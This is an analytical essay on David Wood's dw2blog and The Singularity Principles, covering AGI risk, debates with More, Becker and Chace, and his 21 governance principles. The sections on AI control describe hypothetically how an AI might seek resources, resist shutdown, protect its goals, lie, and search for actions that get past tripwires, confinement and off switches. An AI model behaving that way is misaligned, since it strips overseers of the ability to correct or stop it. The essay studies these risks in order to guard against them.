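# dw2blog: David Wood on AGI risk, the Singularity and the governance of AI

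## David Wood, his blog and what he means by the Singularity

David Wood is a London-based futurist who spent about two decades in the mobile software industry before AI became his main subject. In 1998 he co-founded Symbian, whose operating system ran on many early smartphones, and since March 2008 he has chaired the meetings of London Futurists, a discussion group. He started his personal blog, dw2blog, in 2008 too. Most of it now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Wood means AI that matches or outperforms nearly every individual human across mental tasks. He writes about how AGI could go wrong, who should govern its development, and whether anyone should be building it yet. He sets out his views most fully in his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022), though he has since changed his mind about part of it.

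### From smartphones to AI

The archive begins on 10 June 2008 with a pointer to thirteen articles Wood had written for Symbian's website. His second post, a day later, advertised a London debate on whether emerging technology is more likely to destroy civilisation or to enhance it. Within the week Wood (2008), in *Accelerating Future*, recommended the futurist Michael Anissimov's blog of that name, partly because Anissimov criticised the less careful advocates of "Singularity-style thinking". Wood's later themes therefore appeared almost immediately, but most of the early writing was about phones. That summer he covered open-source licences, trade shows and developer tools, and wrote one long report on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Wood (2008), in *Two fallacies on the value of software*, complained about an airline entertainment system that took half an hour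 to restart, and concluded that ever-cheaper hardware does not produce good software. He later made much the same point to people who forecast AGI from the progress of computer chips.

Another early post marks twenty years since his first day at Psion, a British maker of handheld computers. Wood joined a software team of fewer than twenty on 13 June 1988 and first worked on a text-search routine for a word processor. The team had grown to 155 by 24 June 1998, when Psion's software arm became Symbian, and Symbian employed about 1,600 people a decade later. *Desert Island Desktop, with David Wood* (Spence, 2008) gave Wood's title as executive vice-president of research.

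The blog changed subject in 2009. Wood says he put the word "Futurist" on his business card at the start of that year (Wood, 2015, *A tale of two cities*). In August he moved the blog to its present address, after losing the old one to a cybersquatter, and announced that he would replace work-related pieces with "futurist topics" (Wood, 2009, *Starting over*). In November he reported on a talk about machine superintelligence that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave to fifty people at Birkbeck College (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). In May 2011 he asked readers to imagine a new breed of AI arriving much faster than anyone expected (Wood, 2011, *Future technology*).

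### The blog today, and the book

The latest post, *AGI and Social Coherence* (Wood, 2026), dated 12 October, invites readers to take a survey on how to make AGI strengthen social coherence by 2035 instead of weakening it. The survey comes from the Millennium Project, an international futures-research network. Wood helped to draft the 22 questions behind the network's study of AGI governance and conducted some of the interviews. A reader, Bruce Lloyd, had asked why only humans should answer the survey. Wood includes thirteen slides from Lloyd, which a Google tool produced from the output of ten AI models, and leaves the question open. The previous post, of 23 September, is mostly a long answer from ChatGPT on whether AIs truly understand anything, preceded by a short endorsement from Wood. The only other post of 2026 so far, from February, argues for funding research on ageing. Wood is part-time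 executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which tests anti-ageing treatments on mice. His posts from 2025 contain more of his own reasoning about AI.

Those posts take a few recurring forms, including book reviews, notes from events, replies to critics and lists of arguments. Some of the reviews are ferocious. In July 2025 Wood called Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* the most dangerous book about AI ever written. *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) develops conversations from a summit in Istanbul, and names a system from SingularityNET, an AI venture, among possible safer kinds of AI. Wood has an interest in SingularityNET, since Wood and Angelica (2024) list him as its foresight adviser. His replies to critics include one of June 2023 to the transhumanist philosopher Max More. Wood posts the lists of arguments while still working on them. He introduced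 one in December 2025 as "Not yet an essay, but a set of bullet points"; another, from April 2025, carries a version number and a request for comments. The lists are easy to follow and correct, but many of the bullets are bare assertions.

The book developed in the same way. Wood first set out his "Singularity Principles", 21 recommendations for managing powerful technologies, in the last chapter of the 642-page *Vital Foresight* (2021). In the preface to Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, the full text on the website of his political project, he explains that the principles came to need a short book of their own, and he credits comments on his blog posts among its sources. On 8 June 2022 Wood (2022), in *Pre-publication review*, linked to a draft of every chapter and asked for criticism and endorsements, planning to publish in July. Wood's *The Singularity Principles* (2022) appeared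 on 27 July, at 286 pages. Blog posts from 2023 and 2025 restate the book's arguments for new opponents and refer readers to it for the detail. In August 2025 he announced on the blog that pausing the development of AGI had become a higher priority for him than working out how to govern it.

### AGI, ASI and the Singularity

Wood gave his clearest definitions in the December 2025 list, where AGI matches or outperforms the individual abilities of nearly every human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms the abilities of all humanity combined. His 2022 preface set a lower bar for ASI, requiring only that it exceed human capabilities in every field of mental reasoning. A machine could beat any single person at any mental task and still fall short of what eight billion people can do together.

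For the Singularity he has a short definition and a long one. In the preface it is the emergence of AGI, together with the transformation of the human condition that follows. The long version, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, has four parts, and Wood insists on all of them:

1. The Singularity is a coming radical discontinuity in human history, without precedent.
2. The emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" triggers it.
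3. Once the change starts it is quick, lasting perhaps a decade at most.
4. Nobody can foresee the outcome, for practical purposes.

The two versions describe slightly different events. An AGI that merely matches people satisfies the short version but not the second part of the long one. Wood expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, which would put the two events close together. If superintelligence took another thirty years, it would be unclear which event he meant by the Singularity.

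He traces the first part to the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in the 1950s that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. He traces the fourth to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "singular points", where prediction fails because an influence too small to measure decides a large result, as with a rock balanced on a mountainside.

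Wood sees the objection that there is little reason to hurry to prepare for something whose outcome nobody can foresee. In reply, he compares the Singularity to a bomb wired to a random radioactive trigger. We cannot say when it will explode, but we know the explosion will be devastating. The analogy addresses uncertainty about timing, but it is less helpful for uncertainty about the outcome, since everyone knows what a bomb does and Wood holds that the Singularity could turn out very well. His case for urgency rests on another claim in the chapter, that once superintelligent AI has emerged it will probably be too late for humans to react.

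### What other people mean by it

Wood defines "Singularity" so carefully partly to rule out other senses of the word. Singularity University, which has run courses since 2008, uses it for the disruption of one industry at a time, as when digital photography overtook film. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), applied it to a change in every part of life at once, with humans becoming mainly technological beings. In a third sense, it means machines overtaking humans. Alan Turing predicted in 1951, without using the word, that machines would outstrip us and eventually "take control", which would leave humans depending on AIs as gorillas now depend on humans.

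The fourth sense comes from the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1983 that we would not be able to understand events after the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. A decade later, Vinge described four routes to such intelligence: more powerful individual computers, networks of computers that become intelligent collectively, close links between brains and machines, and biologically enhanced brains. Wood thinks his definition "dovetails" with Vinge's writings, but it is narrower. Only the first two routes clearly end in an AI, so on a strict reading Wood's definition excludes a world transformed by enhanced human brains, which Vinge would count as a singularity.

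He also rejects a popular fifth meaning, the moment when an AI "becomes self-aware". The phrase conflates an AI's ability to inspect and improve its own code, which could speed things up unpredictably, with conscious feelings, which Wood considers irrelevant to the danger.

### Good and bad singularities

Wood borrows a distinction from the novelist David Brin between a positive singularity, which offers ordinary people spectacular advances without compulsion, and a negative one, which people today would find loathsome. He has since added two labels of his own. BGI (Beneficial General Intelligence) is an AGI that turns out well, and CGI (Catastrophic General Intelligence) is one that turns out disastrously. According to Wood and Angelica, the acronym BGI arose during planning for a summit in Panama City in early 2024. Both labels describe results, so engineers can't use them to test an AGI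 in advance.

Wood calls the good outcome as a whole sustainable superabundance, by which he means lasting access for everyone to more than enough clean energy, healthy food, housing and healthcare, with plenty of room for creativity. This is not the same as BGI. In August 2025 he argued that the world could achieve sustainable superabundance with AI only modestly better than what already existed, and that pursuing it through AGI would be very risky.

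The December 2025 list divides the Singularity into two events. The economic singularity comes when AGI does almost all jobs better than people, so that most people lose their economic value and depend on the few who own the machines. The phrase is also the title of a book on the future of jobs by Calum Chace, who hosts the London Futurists podcast with Wood. The technological singularity comes when ASI makes all the key decisions and no human, including the owners, has a real say. In 2022, the technological singularity meant the emergence of AGI. The newer list ties it to ASI instead and places the economic singularity before it, as a separate danger that doesn't involve machines disobeying people.

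### The book's dates

Wood's published timescales reflect his view in 2022. In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* he treats it as credible that AGI will arrive by 2030, and more credible that it will arrive before 2050. Elsewhere in the book he puts the probability at around 10% by 2030 and around 50% by 2050.

He is firmer about why nobody should name a date for AGI. Suppose, he writes, that AI lacks seven of the abilities that make up general intelligence, and researchers set out to supply one. They might fail because the problem is harder than it looked, they might succeed and still have six to go, or the same advance might deliver several of the others because the abilities were never independent. Without knowing which outcome to expect, nobody can say how far off AGI is. Wood thinks it is as wrong to rule out AGI before 2030 as to guarantee it by 2065.

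The reasoning holds up better than the numbers. In 2022 Wood's main example of a language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which he said "lacks any genuine understanding". In May 2025 he commended a report written for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The report's expert panel thought AGI might well arrive within the decade. By September 2026 he said he was baffled by people who insist that AIs have no understanding.

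### The Singularity Shadow

If the prospect is this serious, why do so many informed people shrug at it? Wood puts part of the blame on the Singularity's own supporters. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow* he describes seven overlapping kinds of exaggeration and confusion around the idea:

1. Timescale determinism is confidence in a particular date. Some enthusiasts name 2045 because they extrapolate Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Wood compares them to the Bible scholars who calculated that the rapture would come in 1843.
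2. Outcome determinism is certainty about the result, such as the belief that a supremely intelligent system will automatically be supremely ethical. Unwarranted pessimism falls under the same heading.
3. Hyping means overselling a method, a person or a company, for example to attract investment to a product of no lasting value.
4. Risk complacency is the habit of brushing disaster aside in order to go faster. Wood has in mind people who hope that the Singularity will bring cures for ageing in time to save particular lives.
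5. Term overloading is the use of one word for several ideas, as when people call the moment an AI becomes conscious "the Singularity".
6. Anti-regulation fundamentalism holds that governments must never slow AI down. Wood replies with the rules that made cars safer and removed lead from petrol, and adds that nobody would let nuclear operators decide for themselves which safety checks to skip.
7. Preoccupation is the view that nothing else matters much. In 2020 the blogger Alexander Kruel extended a cartoon of approaching waves, labelled COVID-19, recession and climate change, with two larger ones for bioterrorism and AI. Wood likes the picture but resists the inference that work on climate or weapons is a distraction. Those threats could wreck society before AGI arrives, or leave it so dysfunctional that it builds a flawed one.

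Wood thinks the Shadow does damage in two ways. People inside it make claims that are too optimistic, too precise or too vague, and outsiders who notice these bad claims conclude that the whole subject is equally unsound. He thinks this helps explain why some professors of AI and corporate heads of AI make statements about AGI that are full of errors.

This explanation is plausible, and it commits Wood to criticising his own side, which he does at length. But he names no such professor in the chapter and cites no survey of why experts doubt AGI, and some of them may have technical reasons unrelated to hype. In his review of Becker, Wood agrees with him about Kurzweil's failed predictions and some enthusiasts' casual attitude to present-day harms. He then says Becker made the outsider's mistake, in that he saw real faults in the believers and dismissed the danger along with them. That diagnosis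 could not refute Becker by itself, but Wood spends most of the review arguing directly that AI has room to improve through new chips, synthetic training data and new designs, and that it could become dangerous without copying the human brain.

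## Why Wood thinks advanced AI could escape human control

The danger that Wood accuses Becker of dismissing starts with ordinary software bugs. Wood, who spent two decades in the software industry, set out four "hard truths" in a November 2022 post, *Four options for avoiding an AI cataclysm*. First, complex software has bugs, even when clever people wrote it and it passed its tests, because sooner or later a situation arises that nobody tested. Second, making software more powerful does not remove the bugs, and a faster program may simply reach a terrible result sooner. Third, as AI improves, the pressure grows to use it where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in missile defence, financial trading and the control of hot plasma in fusion reactors. Fourth, there are no simple solutions, and people who believe in one make things worse by encouraging complacency.

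Few programmers would dispute the first two. The growing pressure to deploy matters most to the argument, because the harm a bug can do depends on what the software controls. Engineers normally let a product fail, then fix it. Wood worries that a good track record persuades people to hand over more control, so the worst failure may come after a long run of success.

### Four ways to go wrong

Wood sorts the possible disasters by two questions. Does the fault lie in the design, meaning the goals that people gave the system, or in the implementation that carries them out? And was it there from the start, or did something later override a sound original? Transpolitica's *Special complications with artificial intelligence* has an illustration of each combination:

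1. Defect in implementation: the system aims at the right result and miscalculates. An intervention in the climate sets off a change that nobody foresaw, and humans cannot survive it.
2. Defect in design: the system pursues the goal it has, but its designers specified that goal badly. It preserves the diversity of life on earth by eliminating more than 99% of humans.
3. Design overridden: the designers supply good goals, but different ones emerge as the system develops. Evolution gave humans instincts for spreading their genes, and humans who had learned to think for themselves often acted against them.
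4. Implementation overridden: hackers reconfigure a sound system, from malice or because they think they are improving it.

Defects and hacking are familiar problems in all kinds of software. Goals that emerge by themselves are much less familiar, and the illustration here is only an analogy from biology. Distinguishing these kinds of failure is useful because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Specifying a goal perfectly, for example, would not stop a hacker. The categories can overlap, since a design that lets its goals drift could also be called defective.

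Two systems can also cause trouble together when neither would alone. Wood's example is two online booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, whose programs set prices based on each other's. Profnath repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, while bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule had a commercial purpose, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate, a book starting at, say, $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The real book's price reached $23,698,655.93.

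Anyone could read those two rules and see the problem. But inside, a modern AI system is a vast collection of numbers that no one can explain simply. Wood expects such systems to help design their successors, and that process could magnify a defect too small for anyone to have noticed.

### What a catastrophe requires

Critics often pick out one supposed precondition of the danger, show that it is doubtful and dismiss the rest. In March 2023 Wood responded with a list of what he considers the minimum conditions for a software-induced global catastrophe. The software must meet all five:

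1. It can influence events in the real world, if only by putting psychological pressure on people.
2. It has direct or indirect access to physical means of seriously harming humans.
3. It operates in ways that people might fail to understand or anticipate.
4. It can anticipate what humans might do, then work out and execute countermeasures.
5. It can act quickly or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone switches it off or reconfigures it.

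Wood's list of conditions leaves out sentience because a program that feels nothing can still launch a missile. It leaves out Moore's law because the conditions describe what a system can do, regardless of how fast chips improved. If chip progress slows, the conditions may arrive later, or through better algorithms. The list also omits a "fast take-off", a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Wood writes "software" rather than "AI" to avoid a debate about whether the system is really intelligent. Everybody accepts that software exists and does harm. Wood cites the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, and WannaCry, which disabled hospital equipment around the world in 2017.

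Those cases illustrate the easier conditions. Neither program could predict what its opponents would do next and devise a response, so the fourth condition needs other evidence.

It may not be a minimum condition. One scenario in Wood's book starts from hypersonic missiles, which cover four miles a second and leave people little time to approve a response. Automated defences launch weapons in response to an attack that isn't happening, and every attempt to recall them fails because of flaws in their security system. The weapons hit civilian infrastructure, and other automated systems react with more destruction. None of these machines outwits anyone, so some of the disasters Wood fears need only a fast, badly built machine with access to weapons, rather than the capable opponent the five conditions describe.

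### Why a machine might resist being switched off

All five conditions concern ability, and a system could meet them without hurting anyone. Transpolitica's *The AI Control Problem* explains why it might do harm. Wood starts with what the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. People control stronger animals through technology, greater numbers and cunning, but could not count on any of these against something more intelligent.

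Wood argues that an AI could escape human control without malice or a will to power. He compares its position to that of people and money. People want very different things from life, but nearly all of them want money because it helps with the rest. Similarly, a system that can reason about how to reach its goal is more likely to succeed if it has more memory and processing power, reasons better and is secure against interference. It will not reach that goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. It will therefore tend to gather resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goals, even though no programmer asked for any of this. Wood calls these subsidiary goals, or "AI drives". Safety researchers usually call the idea instrumental convergence.

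The reasoning is strong for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time and can act on the world. It is weaker for one that answers a question and stops, because staying switched on gains it nothing after it has answered. Other reasons can also outweigh a reason to do something, as when people turn down money because earning it would be too much trouble or would mean breaking a promise. "Almost any goal" is therefore too broad without a further claim about how single-mindedly the system pursues its goal. Within six months of publishing the book, Wood wanted to look again at AI that only advises.

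### Eight remedies

Wood reviews eight solutions that people tend to suggest when they first hear of the problem, and thinks none is enough.

One safeguard is to verify the software completely before releasing it. But test tools have blind spots, some programs alter their own code as they run, and a program can match its specification perfectly when the specification overlooked something. Wood also cites Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can determine in advance whether any given program will ever finish. The incomplete specification is a harder problem than Turing's result, because engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they write it with that in mind.

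Three of the remedies concern the machine's motives. The first is to leave out emotion and volition, but the drives come from reasoning about goals, so they would remain. The second is to trust a superintelligent machine to become ethical on its own. Wood answers that intelligence can serve many different goals, and that a machine might learn that honesty is usually useful and still lie when it isn't. It might also adopt an ethics that people would hate, such as one that favors fewer humans and more animals of other kinds. The third is to hardwire human wellbeing into the machine as its highest priority. Wood takes this more seriously and devotes a chapter to it, as the AI alignment problem, but he points out that an aligned machine could still miscalculate or be hacked.

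The other four limit the machine: an off switch, tripwires that shut it down if it exceeds set bounds, confinement without direct access to the outside world, and restrictions on its resources or actions. These require the designers to anticipate every kind of failure, but the problem arose because their foresight was imperfect, and a machine with subsidiary goals has reason to find whatever they missed. Off switches could also fail without any cunning by the machine. Large systems run on many computers, and society comes to depend on the infrastructure they share, so turning everything off would do great damage. People may also realize too late that a shutdown is needed.

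Wood still sees a use for some of these measures, and includes verification and tripwires among his 21 principles. He shows that each measure can fail by itself, but not how well several would work together. If three safeguards each missed one dangerous action in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But a machine that understood the safeguards might look for an action that all three would miss.

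### Max More and the arithmetic of risk

In *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* (2023), Max More quoted eight conditions, from a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan, that must all hold before AI threatens humanity. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (have goals of its own and act on them), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. Krishnan's original list, in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, has a ninth condition, that the AI develops fast. Krishnan modelled the list on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. Several of those factors are fractions, and multiplying enough fractions gives a small number.

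Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that there are many separate routes to disaster. People might misconfigure an AI or hack it, it might have design flaws or meet an environment its creators hadn't expected, or it might interact badly with other AIs. So the probabilities, he argued, should be added. Some invented numbers help to show what is at stake:

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
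|---|---|---|
| Eight necessary conditions, independent, 50% each | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| Eight necessary conditions, 90% each given the earlier ones | 0.9⁸ | 43% |
| Four separate routes, 10% each, simply added | 4 × 0.1 | 40% |
| Four independent routes, 10% each, at least one occurs | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |
| Four independent adverse factors, 10% each, at least two occur | 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ | 5% |

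Multiplying the probabilities is right when every condition has to hold, as long as each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met. Krishnan assumes his conditions are independent. He concedes that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", but expects people to account for the correlations when they choose their numbers. The result depends heavily on whether they do, as the first two rows show. An AI that is already intelligent, agentic and able to act in the world is surely harder to control than one that is none of these.

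Adding the routes' probabilities gives the exact chance of at least one occurring only if no two can occur together. Otherwise the sum counts overlaps more than once. Four independent routes at 30% each add up to 120%, when the chance of at least one is 76%. But the routes may not be independent. If the same careless developers were behind all of them, the routes would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one of four 10% routes would fall from 34% towards 10%.

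Wood argues more convincingly that Krishnan's conditions aren't all necessary. The two booksellers' programs did their damage by interacting, so neither was unique. A hacked system can do harm without an alien morality, and a false alarm in a missile defence can do harm without deception. But those who multiply the probabilities are right that any one route is a chain of events. Wood's five minimum conditions also form a chain, since they must all hold at once. A sound estimate would multiply the probabilities along each route and then combine the routes, allowing for overlap.

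Wood also undermines his own arithmetic later in the same post, where he says that catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more factors together. This is a stricter requirement than a single failure, so the last row of the table gives 5% instead of 34%. With ten factors at 10% each, the chance rises to 26%, but it still isn't calculated by adding the individual probabilities.

More replied in a comment three days later. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had gone on in his essay to list obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought such a list mostly suited the specific case of AI doom, but agreed that Wood's additive approach made sense for the full range of AI risks. So the two were partly estimating different things. More also rejected the charge of "binary thinking" in Wood's title, and his argument is stronger here, because More's essay proposed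 holding the makers and users of AI liable for harm and listed measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He did oppose a central government department for AI, because he expects the industry to capture such regulators. Wood thinks regulators can let developers learn from local harms and still be much stricter where an error could ruin everyone.

### Adam Becker and the billionaires

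More accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but disputes how likely that is. The science writer Adam Becker thinks superintelligence is imaginary. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) examines the future that technology billionaires have in mind for everyone else, in which trillions of humans live in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. He finds no good evidence for it, and calls the idea of a technological Singularity "unscientific" and "specious".

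According to Wood, Becker argues that superintelligence would require a complete understanding of the human brain and a minutely detailed copy of it. Becker considers this far off because single neurons may do significant computation and brain scanning has made little progress. Becker also argues that intelligence is too complicated to reduce to one number that a machine could keep raising, that exponential trends such as Moore's law slow down and stop, and that an AI able to examine its own thoughts would surely be kinder.

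Wood thinks most of these objections miss the danger. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) replies that developers now grow AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems acquire abilities nobody specified. The abilities that matter, in his view, are observing, predicting, planning interventions and learning from the results. To the objection that intelligence can't be reduced to a single number, he responds by imagining chimpanzees who reassure one another that they will stay in charge of their own future because no one measure captures everything humans do better. He also argues that progress doesn't need to follow a smooth curve, as long as it reaches the point where AI improves the design of further AI. Nor would an AI that could analyse its own thoughts necessarily be benevolent, he suggests, since some people who are good at this are psychopaths.

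Wood is right that a machine can be dangerous without resembling a brain, and that the end of one trend in chips doesn't put a ceiling on AI. But he is unfair to call Becker's targets "strawmen". Wood concedes that some AI researchers may once have thought it necessary to understand and copy the brain, and he has himself criticised enthusiasts for extrapolating Moore's law. Becker's book is about the beliefs of Silicon Valley, so it is fair for him to criticise bad arguments that influential people really make. If Wood reports him correctly, Becker's mistake is to conclude that no serious danger remains once those arguments have failed.

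It is hard to tell from the review whether Wood reports Becker correctly, because he quotes only a few words of the book and paraphrases the rest with scorn. He rightly objects when Becker sets aside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's views on AI because of Bostrom's remarks about race. But Wood also avoids engaging with the views of the book's readers when he attributes its good ratings partly to their "psychological hunger" to despise the rich. By contrast, Karpf, who teaches a class on the history of the digital future, praised the book in *Book Review* as "a serious treatment of unserious ideas".

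Wood ends by comparing Becker to people who deny the risks of climate change. He says both treat uncertainty as a reason to relax, when not knowing where a tipping point lies is a reason to take more care. His point about uncertainty is fair, but the two risks are supported by different kinds of evidence, since geologists can find abrupt climate changes in the earth's past and there is no earlier superintelligence to study.

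### Does it matter whether AI understands?

People also often dismiss the danger because they think AI has no "true understanding". In an answer that Wood endorsed in September 2026, ChatGPT compared this dispute to asking whether a submarine truly swims, and distinguished several meanings of understanding. Current AIs have some understanding if the word means having an internal model that supports predictions and solves new problems. Connecting words to the physical world is a stronger test, but people also know about black holes and ancient Rome without having encountered either, and newer systems handle images and sound and can learn from the results of their actions. If understanding requires conscious experience, there is no accepted test for whether an AI has it.

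Wood drew particular attention to the end of the answer, where ChatGPT concluded that an AI could become extraordinarily good at modelling the world, predicting people and achieving goals without any humanlike conscious understanding, so the lack of such understanding gives "surprisingly little reassurance" about what the AI may eventually do. The conclusion follows, and it agrees with Wood's decision in 2023 to leave sentience off his list of minimum conditions. Coming from an AI doesn't make the argument stronger, since a language model can assemble the standard philosophical replies whether or not it understands them.

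Some kinds of understanding still matter to Wood's argument. The fourth condition on that list requires software that can anticipate and counter what people will do, which takes an accurate model of how people behave. If AI systems could never form such a model, that would be a real objection to his argument, at least for disasters in which the machine has to outwit someone.

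## The Singularity Principles and the politics they call for

### Four ways to avoid disaster

On 2 November 2022, about three months after *The Singularity Principles* came out, Wood debated it with his co-host Calum Chace on the London Futurists podcast. Chace described three routes to a good outcome from superintelligent AI: luck, mathematical methods that keep the machines safe, and merging with them. Wood thought none of these was enough and proposed greater wisdom instead. According to the podcast's notes, Chace was "in part, unconvinced", so the next day Wood wrote *Four options for avoiding an AI cataclysm* to argue the point at greater length.

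Wood argues that a machine could be superintelligent without being kind or free of serious mistakes. Its software could still contain errors, and even software with no errors might be superb at something harmful that its designers wanted, such as manipulating customers to raise a company's share price. He didn't completely reject the idea that greater intelligence might bring kindness, though. In February 2023 he called for more research into whether an AGI might arrive at universal values that include human flourishing, and whether people could make that more likely.

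On engineered safety, Wood imagines two brilliant researchers, Mary and Flo, who find a method that stops their AI from ever harming humanity. He wishes them well, but argues that their success wouldn't stop other engineers who are rushing to win market share from releasing an unsafe AI first. This is his best point against the three routes, because a safety method protects the public only if everyone who builds dangerous AI uses it.

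Wood thinks merging humans with AI would fail because the biological brain would hold the combination back, and pure AIs would overtake it. A person with superhuman intelligence might also use it to settle grudges or pursue vanity projects.

Wood uses "greater wisdom" to mean that societies agree on things people shouldn't do even when they can, and enforce the agreement through moral pressure and law. Chace replied that nobody will settle humanity's moral debates before AGI arrives, which would leave Wood depending on luck. Wood pointed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people can agree on general moral principles, but Chace said it was very broad and often ignored. Solving morality seemed even harder to him than the mathematical work, and he came away thinking merging was the best hope.

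Chace is right if wisdom requires an answer to the old questions of ethics, but in the blog post Wood proposes starting with narrow questions, such as when to welcome facial recognition or AI that supervises weapons, and looking for wider principles afterwards. Countries with very different moral traditions already follow common rules for air traffic. The bigger difficulty is that an agreement about what AI must not do is little use unless engineers can build AI that doesn't do it. With enough wisdom, people could adopt Mary and Flo's method everywhere, but nobody has found that method yet.

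Other interviewers were less critical of the book. Introducing his third interview with Wood, *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, Danaylov (2022) called the book a "unique, comprehensive, and principled framework". Singularity University's *Principles of Singularity* is another podcast conversation with Wood. Neither is an independent review. Chace's criticism is more useful, but it also comes from a colleague of Wood's.

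### The 21 principles

The principles are Wood's attempt to turn wisdom into working rules. They cover biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Goals and outcomes (6) | Ask whether the intended result is desirable; identify effects on outsiders; have independent experts review the plan; include reviewers from different backgrounds; study everything the technology will interact with; anticipate fat tails (extreme outcomes) |
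| The technology (6) | Reject opacity; design systems that withstand shocks; make it possible to verify them before release; make it possible to monitor them in use; tell users about known risks; be open about compromises in the design |
| Development (5) | Hold developers accountable; punish false claims about products; favour cooperation on safety; test products in simulations; maintain human oversight |
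| Evolution and enforcement (4) | Win broad public agreement on the principles; supply money, staff or incentives where developers fall short of them; halt development if they still aren't upheld; write them into law |

Much of this is ordinary good practice. A team should write down what it wants before it becomes attached to one solution, show the plan to outsiders, and build something that people can test beforehand and monitor afterwards. Five of the principles would restrict AI companies more severely.

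"Anticipate fat tails" is a warning that extreme results can be more common than the normal distribution (the bell curve) implies. Under that distribution, a measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean turns up about three times in a thousand. With one measurement a day, you would wait more than a million years on average for one beyond six. But the curve is a safe guide only when many independent influences produce the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank holds 100 investments and the value of each typically varies by $1 million. If they vary independently, gains and losses partly cancel, and the total typically varies by only $10 million, because the spread grows with the square root of the number of investments. If a crisis makes them all fall by $1 million together, the bank loses $100 million, which is ten times the standard deviation it calculated by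 assuming independence.

In 2007, banks found that years of good performance were poor evidence about the worst case. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood quotes the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who reported "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" that August. Wood wants developers to ask whether the world could cope with total ruin, as well as with significant harm.

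The principle "Reject opacity" allows exceptions. Something can be useful before anyone understands how it works, as aspirin was from its introduction by Bayer in 1897 until 1971. In Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics*, Wood accepts that opaque systems, including many neural networks, can do good for a while, provided that someone monitors them and can correct a failure before it becomes ruinous. He would reject them where a failure could escalate faster than anyone could fix it, and he warns against scaling up a system from the safer situation to the more dangerous one. He also wants proof that any explanation of an AI's behaviour reflects what happens inside it, because a system could produce a plausible but false one.

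Under "maintain human oversight", AI can recommend how to design and develop products, but people must approve anything serious or contentious. Several independent AIs should check the recommendations, and people should practise making decisions without AI. In Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, Wood justifies this oversight on the grounds that AI systems are "for the time being" limited in their general understanding. This reason is weak because it stops applying as AI improves, when oversight would matter most. Wood (2026) gives a better reason in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, a list of 28 commitments from July, where he argues that no system should gain irreversible authority over humanity merely because it is more intelligent or efficient.

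If a project breaks the principles and something blocks attempts to fix it, Wood wants development to halt. He means this for particular projects, since he rejected a general ban on AGI in the book. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement* he compares the halt to the cord that let any worker on Toyota's production line stop production on noticing a serious problem. Stopping slowed output at first but later improved quality and reliability. The comparison helps to show that stopping can be worthwhile, but Toyota itself gained from making better cars. A company that halts an AI project may lose the market to a rival, while the public bears much of the harm if it carries on. Wood sees this, so he wants the principles in law, with penalties, and democratic politics strong enough to resist companies that can "purchase the support of tame politicians". He cites as a precedent the American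 antitrust legislation that reduced the power of the railway, steel and oil companies from the 1890s onward.

### An invented case

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a national electricity grid, deciding from moment to moment which power stations to use and when to charge batteries. The company writes down its goal, fewer blackouts at lower cost, and considers other ways to reach it, such as buying more batteries. It then tests the agent in one district for two years without a serious failure. Outside reviewers notice that neighbouring grids and thousands of home batteries are about to adopt the same AI model. On the first very hot evening after everyone switches, every copy of the model might make the same mistake at once. The trial can't rule this out, because people still ran the neighbouring grids at the time.

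Nobody can fully explain the agent's decisions either. Wood could tolerate that in the district, where engineers can take over and the likely worst case is a few hours without power. He would reject it for the whole country if a failure could spread faster than engineers could contain it. Engineers can't approve every adjustment, since some happen within seconds, so they have to oversee the agent by approving its limits and any changes to its software, and by regularly rehearsing how to run the grid without it. If the company disables an alarm to meet its launch date and refuses to restore it, the expansion stops, and a regulator has the legal power to enforce this.

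The principles raise useful questions early here, but whoever applies them must still make the hardest judgments. Wood sets no standard for how well engineers must understand a system, or for how small the chance of a national blackout must be. If the agent would have prevented deaths in ordinary blackouts, halting for a year would also lead to deaths, and telling people about that trade-off doesn't resolve it.

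### Who would enforce the rules

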